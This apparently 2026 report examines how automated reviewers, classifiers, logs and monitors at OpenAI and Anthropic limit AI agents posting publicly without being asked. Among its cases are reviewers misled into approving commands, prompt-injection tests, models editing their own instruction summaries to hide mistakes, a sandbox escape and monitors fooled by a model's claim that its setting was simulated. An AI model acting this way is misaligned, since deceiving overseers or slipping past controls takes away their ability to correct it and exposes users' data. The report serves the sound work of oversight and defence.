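The 90.3% figure is the most relevant to overreach, and unintended data transfers include cases like the PDF comment. But OpenAI didn't publish a separate figure for public posts. A reviewer that focuses on serious harm might well approve a polite comment that nobody asked for, and that approval might not count as a mistake in OpenAI's test.

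OpenAI warns that Auto-review is not "a guarantee of security". Its testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. OpenAI is fixing those cases but doesn't expect this kind of system ever to give certainty. It also doesn't offer Auto-review as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. The published figures come from a reviewer running on GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released a new version. Recall may have improved, because OpenAI found that stronger models were better reviewers.

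### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, doesn't depend on a sandbox. It always allows tools that can't change anything, and it allows edits to files in the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Terminal commands, web requests and connected tools normally go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks them.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If that decision is to block, it reviews the action again and writes out its reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the decision and keeps text on a malicious web page from reaching the classifier directly. A separate scan checks what the agent reads for planted instructions and adds a warning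 if it finds any.

The default rules treat publishing as a risk. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent tries to get help with a script by sharing it on a public GitHub page. The classifier blocks this because the user may consider the script confidential. The classifier is also supposed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, so an instruction to "find out whether there is a fix" should not count as permission to comment.

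An existing permission can bypass these checks. Auto mode suspends very broad permission rules, such as one that allows any Python command, but narrower rules still take effect before the classifier runs. If the invoicing company had used Claude Code with its GitHub connector set to "always allow", the comment would probably have been posted without review.

Anthropic published results for three sets of actions.

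| Test set | Quick decision only | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by staff: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most false alarms but also lets through more actions that the classifier should block. This is a reasonable tradeoff for ordinary programming, where blocking one harmless action in twelve would frustrate users. A customer that cared only about public posts might prefer the stricter first decision.

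Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It comes from only 52 real mistakes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a vague request such as "clean up the PR" as permission for something more drastic.

The company concluded that auto mode is much safer than skipping permissions but arguably less safe than carefully reviewing every action, which its later study suggests few people do.

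Auto mode has changed a lot since then. Anthropic introduced it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a research preview for one type of business plan. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it became the default on most paid plans in August, and from version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most Claude apps.

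The classifier now also checks whether a code upload or pull request is going to a public, private or trusted place. Anthropic has added "hard denies" for actions the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending code or secrets outside the company, and customers can add their own. Despite the name, hard denies are still statistical safeguards, because an AI model has to recognise the action before it can refuse it.

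Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. These attacks were more malicious than ordinary agent mistakes, so the 7% doesn't replace the earlier 17%.

After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decisions back to the user. If no user is present because the agent is running in a script, the program stops.

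### What outside tests found

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues ran the first independent test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, and got much worse results. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the extent of the change or the acceptable risk was not. The agent made 253 changes in response. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the changes it should have stopped.

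Part of the problem was that auto mode doesn't review file edits in the project folder, which made up 36.8% of the 253 changes. But even among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it allowed 70.3% of the ones it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose difficult requests. Of their two figures, the 70.3% is more relevant to posting, since editing a private file publishes nothing. Their tasks involved system maintenance, not comments, and Anthropic has updated the classifier since April, but the PDF request was ambiguous in the same way. If a customer's staff write short, vague instructions, a reviewer is likely to do worse than its developer's average.

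Prompt injection results look far better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. GPT-5.6 Sol let through 5.83% of attempts with Auto-review, and 19.03% when it had full access and no reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

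Auto mode accounts for only a little of the zero success rate. Without it, attacks on the same Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the reviewer had very little to catch. Later in August, a security researcher reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four of every five runs, though the samples were very small, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

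Reviewers can also miss harm because a command looks innocent. In two tests described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), auto mode allowed the exact command the user had requested, but one command also overwrote source code and the other deleted three database tables. The paper proposes running each command in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. The report added about $0.002 to the cost of a task, and the median decision took about three seconds with or without it. A similar report could help with posts if it showed what a command was trying to send and where.

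### A million actions with 90.3% recall

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, and one in 100,000 is an attempt to publish something nobody asked for. The rate is an assumption, since nobody has published a real one. Suppose also that every attempt reaches a reviewer with 90.3% recall. The reviewer stops about nine of the ten expected attempts and misses 9.7% of them, so the expected number of unwanted posts is

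1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.097 = 0.97

If the actions are independent and equally likely to produce a post that gets through, the chance of at least one such post is 1 − (1 − 0.00000097)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%.

The next table repeats the calculation with other published recall figures. These figures come from different tests, few of which involved public posts, so the table shows only how much recall matters and can't be used to rank the products.

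| Check before the action | Recall | Expected posts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| A person, as in Anthropic's study | 13.6% | 8.6 | More than 99.9% |
| Auto mode on real overeager actions | 83% | 1.7 | 82% |
| Auto-review on invented overeager actions | 90.3% | 0.97 | 62% |
| Auto-review on selected injections | 99.3% | 0.07 | 7% |

To bring the chance below 5%, the reviewer would need recall of about 99.5%.

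Attempts are often not independent. All ten might come from one recurring situation, such as a weekly report, that the reviewer either always recognises or always misses. The expected number of posts would still be 0.97, but there would be a 90.3% chance of no posts and a 9.7% chance of ten.

If the agent retried once after each refusal, and each retry were as likely to get through as the first attempt, the expected number of posts would rise to about 1.8 and the chance of at least one to 84%. This is a good reason to end a task after repeated refusals.

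At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a reviewer would block about 4,000 harmless actions in a million while stopping nine unwanted posts. A person who had to check every blocked action would soon be approving those without reading them carefully, too.

An agent with an offline terminal, cached search, and no connected tools or logged-in browser has no means of posting, so as long as the sandbox works, its expected number of posts is zero regardless of how many actions it takes. If the control is a reviewer instead, going from one million actions to five million would raise the chance of an unwanted post from 62% to over 99%.

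## Logs and monitoring of agents in live use

When an automated reviewer lets an unwanted post through, it has classified the post as acceptable, so it sends no warning. The customer has to find out from its own records, the developer's monitoring or a stranger's complaint. Good records can show how a post happened, and OpenAI now monitors some customers' agents while they work. But records and monitoring usually come too late to stop a post, and neither has produced a published rate of unrequested posts.

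### What a log has to show

If a maintainer of the PDF library asks the invoicing company why its comment names a client, the company will need the seven details in the table to reconstruct what happened. The last column shows where it might find them if it used one of OpenAI's workspace agents.

| Detail | In the PDF case | In OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Find out why the export crashes and whether there is a fix | The trace of the run |
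| Tool call | Create a comment | Events for each connector call requested and completed |
| Account | The engineer's login or a shared one | An event for the connector's login |
| Destination | The library's project and issue number | The connector call, if the record includes its details |
| Content | The full comment, including the file path | The connector call, if the record includes its details |
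| Approval | None, because of the "always allow" setting | No event listed, but the agent's settings may help |
| Time | When the agent requested the comment and when the call finished | The times of the connector events |

When an agent posts a public comment that leaks information, the company needs a record of the agent's instructions to tell whether the engineer asked for the comment. It also needs a copy of the comment to tell what leaked if somebody has since deleted it. To tell whether the agent overreached or followed a prompt injection, the company also needs the text the agent read just before it posted.

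OpenAI lists "connector-call metadata" among the data it may store. This metadata might show that the agent called the comment tool at 14:02 but not include the text it posted. A customer can check by having the agent post a comment in a private test project and looking for the text in the exported log.

OpenAI's list of logged events does not include approvals, but customers can retrieve each agent's full configuration and a record of every change to it. If an agent was set to "Never ask" when it posted a comment, the customer knows that nobody had to approve the comment. If the agent was set to "Always ask", somebody should have approved the comment, but the customer may not be able to tell who.

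An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a log. ITPro reports that OpenAI found 27 instances in which an unreleased model changed its own instructions by editing the summaries it used to continue its work. GPT-5.6 Sol also altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes. Customers therefore need records that the agent can't alter, such as OpenAI's exported log files, which can't be changed once written.

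### Why the log can't stop the post

OpenAI offers these logs to eligible Enterprise and Edu customers. Each file covers roughly ten minutes, and 99% of events reach the logs within 30 minutes. The system may deliver an event more than once, which could make one comment look like two, so each event has an identifier that lets the customer remove duplicates.

If the agent comments at 14:02, GitHub publishes the comment and sends its notifications almost at once, but the event may not reach the log until 14:32. Even if the company's software reads every new file immediately and alerts a security analyst, the analyst may not start work until half an hour after the client's name became public. One event in 100 can take longer, which could mean 50 events a day for an agent that generates 5,000.

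Half an hour is fast enough to prevent some repeats. If a scheduled agent posts the same mistaken comment every hour, the company could switch it off after the first one. It could also export all the comment calls from the past month and compare each with its instruction. Reading 200 comments would take a person an afternoon and give the company its own rough error rate for posts made through connected apps. The listed events include little information about posts from a terminal or browser, so the company would have to check the traces of individual runs for those.

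### How OpenAI monitors customers' agents

A developer can watch an agent more closely than a customer reading exported logs can. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's own training, tests and staff. It also describes safeguards for outside use of the company's Astra models. The version for customers checks for signs that an agent has misread its instructions, and can pause some conversations and alert a customer's security team.

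The system described in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for API customers, works in parallel with the agent, whereas Auto-review decides before an action runs. The guide warns that an action may be finished before the system finds a problem, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo the action.

Coverage depends on how the customer reaches the model. Responses and Chat Completions are two interfaces that OpenAI offers to programmers.

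| Route to a covered model | Monitoring | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | Yes | Yes, though the user can sometimes let the agent continue |
| Responses API, using a supported method to preserve the conversation | Yes | Yes, and the conversation can't resume |
| Responses API, without such a method | Yes | No, only alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

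OpenAI can stop an agent only if it recognises that a new request continues a conversation it has already flagged. It can't do this if the customer's program doesn't use one of the supported methods for linking requests. If two companies use the same model for the same task, OpenAI might therefore be able to stop only one of their agents.

When OpenAI stops an API conversation, the customer's program receives an error. OpenAI tells customers to take no further actions in that conversation and not to retry automatically. Many programs retry after an error, and one that restarted the task could post the same comment twice. The customer's own software may also still be running a tool when an alert reports a successful pause, so the alert doesn't prove that the agent has stopped.

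OpenAI lists transfers of sensitive data, access to sensitive data and destructive changes as examples of what the system looks for. The PDF comment might qualify because it included a client's name, but a polite, unrequested comment with nothing confidential in it might not. Public posting isn't among the examples, so a customer shouldn't assume that posting alone would trigger an intervention.

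### Who sees the alert

Inside OpenAI, high-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes when paging is on, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI doesn't routinely send flagged cases from customers' agents to its human reviewers. This is reasonable, because many companies wouldn't want OpenAI's employees reading their work, and a company's own staff can better judge whether a post was authorised. But a flagged case may go unreviewed if the customer doesn't look at it.

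Companies have to set up the alerts themselves. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that only a workspace owner can set them up for ChatGPT, and that the API has separate settings for each project. Personal accounts don't have these alerts, so their users have to rely on the notice in the product. The API's first message contains only an identification number, which the customer's software uses to fetch the alert. The alert may give a category of concern, but it doesn't include a transcript.

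A company also needs someone to read the alerts. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the October post, describes how false alarms limit OpenAI's system. Only alerts about frontier training can wake staff at any hour. Alerts for other work are limited to office hours, and those for internal Codex use are off. A small company with no night staff is unlikely to do better.

OpenAI didn't publish the monitor's detection rates in that post, according to Diario TI. Customers therefore can't estimate how many unwanted posts it would miss, though they can make at least a rough estimate for Auto-review. OpenAI says the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and recommends that customers keep human approval for consequential actions.

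### What zero data retention hides

Some companies handle health records or have promised their clients confidentiality, so they can't let a developer keep their prompts. OpenAI offers eligible API customers zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says its staff can't review this content, although OpenAI does keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

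Automated safety checks still run, but the existing ones examine each interaction separately, so they can miss a pattern across several. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. Similarly, if the bug-research agent left a friendly comment in 40 projects, each during a separate task, any one comment could look helpful even though all 40 together would look like spam.

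Zero data retention also makes alerts less informative. OpenAI may leave the reason blank, and it can't give the customer a detailed explanation or let the conversation resume. The customer has to use its own log to work out what triggered the alert. If it kept no log, the details may be lost.

Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed on 19 August, is meant to let automated systems compare related interactions without showing the content to staff. Customers can store the content on infrastructure they control. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores the content encrypted and the customer holds the keys. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI sees only its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more, for instance to appeal a decision.

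OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to begin a wider rollout in September. At the end of October, Diario TI still reported that zero data retention could limit the context available to OpenAI's monitor. The new system might eventually detect an agent that ignores an order to stop, but it is less likely to detect 40 friendly comments unless someone has defined them as a risk.

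Some recent frontier models have been available only to customers who let the provider keep sensitive content for safety monitoring. OpenAI argues that many organisations can't accept this condition. Private Safety Processing would be a reasonable compromise, but OpenAI's staff would still learn little about an unwanted post unless the customer chose to tell them.

### What a million tool calls showed

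Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence about customers' own agents. It analysed 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from Anthropic's public API and, separately, sessions in Claude Code. The data cover late 2025 and early 2026, before automated review became the default in Claude Code.

For the API sample, Claude read each tool call with the instructions and conversation that came before it. It estimated how risky the action was, how independently the agent was working and whether a person was involved. Anthropic grouped similar calls and studied the groups because its privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the underlying data.

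| Claude's estimate | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval | 80% |
| A person involved in some way | 73% |
| An action that can't be reversed, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

The first two figures are probably too high, because Anthropic checked Claude's work and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

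The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions, but it doesn't measure how often agents posted without being asked. Many of those actions were probably emails that the customer wanted. Claude might also have classified a GitHub comment as reversible, because the author can delete it. Some of the actions may have been simulated, since Anthropic couldn't tell whether a customer's tool worked as described.

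Anthropic could use the same method to ask a more useful question, which is whether each call published something and whether the user had asked for it. Claude would often have enough of the conversation to make a guess. But unrequested posts may be very rare. If one call in 100,000 were such a post, the sample would contain about ten. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other calls, that would add about 1,000 false cases, and nobody would be able to read them all to find the real ten.

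Anthropic also doesn't publish groups with too few calls or customers. This protects privacy but could hide the rare mistakes that a worried customer wants to know about. Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into one session either, so the sample shows individual actions without the longer work they belonged to.

### When users interrupt

Anthropic runs Claude Code, so it can link requests made there. New users let Claude act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

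This is a sensible way to supervise programming, because a user can undo a bad edit, but it is much less suitable for posts. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and a user who checks after ten seconds may find the comment already published. Anthropic argues against rules that make people approve every action, and the evidence on careless approvals supports that. A company could still let the agent edit code freely and require approval only when it writes to outsiders.

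Claude also stops by itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude stops at the right moments. The study didn't measure how often Claude posted without asking when it should have asked.

OpenAI says evidence from live use has related problems. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, monitors can miss them, and when a safeguard blocks an action, researchers can't see what the model would have done next. OpenAI's staff also give their agents different work than most customers do, so a low failure rate inside OpenAI wouldn't prove a low rate elsewhere.

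### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million transcripts is weaker evidence about live use than its size suggests, because the groups of transcripts it names came mainly from testing and training. Anthropic lists all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many other evaluations, training environments, logs from subagents (agents that work for another agent) "and more". It doesn't describe the collection as a sample of customers' work.

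The search found all four known incidents, which is mildly reassuring, but four cases are too few to show that it finds nearly everything. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these incidents before the search began, so they were an easier test than incidents nobody had seen.

Anthropic separately tested its monitors on the three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught them reliably. But monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the PyPI upload, because they accepted Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor could miss an unauthorized public post in the same way if it relies on the agent's claim that the customer wanted it, so comparing the post with the customer's own words is safer.

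The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. Most customers would have an easier job because they have far fewer transcripts. But they first have to keep those transcripts, and few are likely to have staff who know what to look for.

So neither the search nor the autonomy study gives a rate of unrequested posts. Measuring that rate would require a sample of customers' tasks, a record of everything the agents published during them, and a reliable way to tell which posts the customers had wanted. If some customers volunteered their logs, this could be done without giving a developer access to everyone else's data.

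### Tracing a post to an agent

Someone outside the company starts with less information than the company has. The PDF comment is easy to trace because it appears under the engineer's GitHub account. The maintainer can write to the engineer, and the company can search its log for the issue number and time. The app's badge may be the only sign that software was involved, and it doesn't prove that the engineer didn't write the text.

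A wiki edit made without a login is harder to trace. The site may record the time and a network address, but the address often belongs to a cloud provider with thousands of customers. The researchers who investigated DseWiki had to rely on usernames that referred to OpenAI and on traffic from Microsoft's cloud. A prankster could choose such a username, so these clues were strongest together.

A signed web request can give better evidence of who sent it than a browser name, since an ordinary program can pretend to be Chrome by copying the name. The company running the agent signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature using a matching public key that the company publishes. A program without the secret key can't produce a valid signature. If the signature also covers the time and destination, it is hard to copy and reuse elsewhere.

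At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests. Even if they all did, a signature would normally identify the service but not the customer. To identify the customer, the wiki's owner would have to give the developer the time and page address, and the developer would have to match them to a session, so both would need to have kept their records.

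Signatures also don't cover all requests from agents. If Codex runs a command on an engineer's laptop that contacts a website, the request leaves from the company's network without passing through OpenAI's servers. With open-source agents, the owner would have to choose to sign requests. The person who ran MJ Rathbun wanted to stay anonymous, so they would have had little reason to sign.

Honest customers may also hesitate to identify their agents, because a site that can recognise agents can block them. Wikimedia wants AI companies to make their agents easy to identify, but a company whose agent needs to read many sites may prefer it to look like an ordinary visitor. As a compromise, the company could identify the agent only when it writes, by adding the company's name and a run number to every post, much as GitHub's own agents add a hidden marker. A maintainer could then quote the number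 in a complaint, and the company could use it to find the right log.

### Who has to be told

A company or developer that traces a post may have to report it. The reporting schemes cover developers' own incidents much better than a stray comment posted by a customer's agent.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes OpenAI's voluntary framework for reporting misalignment. Any employee can flag a case, and investigators then consider what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which may involve notifying outsiders or a broader safety review, have no deadline.

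Senior safety and alignment leaders at OpenAI decide whether a case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express. The published reports cover what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the problem. OpenAI can publish before it has a complete fix, so reports should come out sooner than when it waited to collect several cases.

The framework could include a case from a customer's agent, but only if an OpenAI employee knows about it. OpenAI's monitor doesn't routinely send customers' cases to staff, so many would never reach anyone who could flag them. A customer that wants OpenAI to investigate should therefore report the case and be ready to share its logs, especially if it uses zero data retention.

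European rules set firmer deadlines but apply only to more serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, so the public and the person named in a post might not hear about the incident.

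These deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. A false police tip from a customer's agent that led to a wrongful arrest might be serious enough to report, but the developer may not know about it. The PDF comment almost certainly wouldn't need to be reported.

OpenAI has asked the US Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web. The rule might apply to the NanoGPT pull request, because the model got around its sandbox. It wouldn't apply to an agent that used a comment tool its customer had left switched on, because the agent wouldn't have circumvented a security control.

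Developers sometimes notify affected people when no rule requires it. After acknowledging the German wiki edits, OpenAI said it was still contacting parties that its models had affected in less significant ways, SiliconANGLE reports. OpenAI could do this because it had run the agents and could search its own records. When a customer runs the agent, the developer may not know which websites the agent used.

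The customer therefore usually has to tell people. If a post exposes personal data, data protection law may require the customer to notify a regulator or the people affected, and its contracts may require it to tell clients about a leak. OpenAI advises that, before administrators widely deploy agents that can write to outside systems, they agree on how to handle incidents and reverse changes. In the PDF case, that means deciding beforehand who removes the comment, who answers the maintainer and who calls the client.
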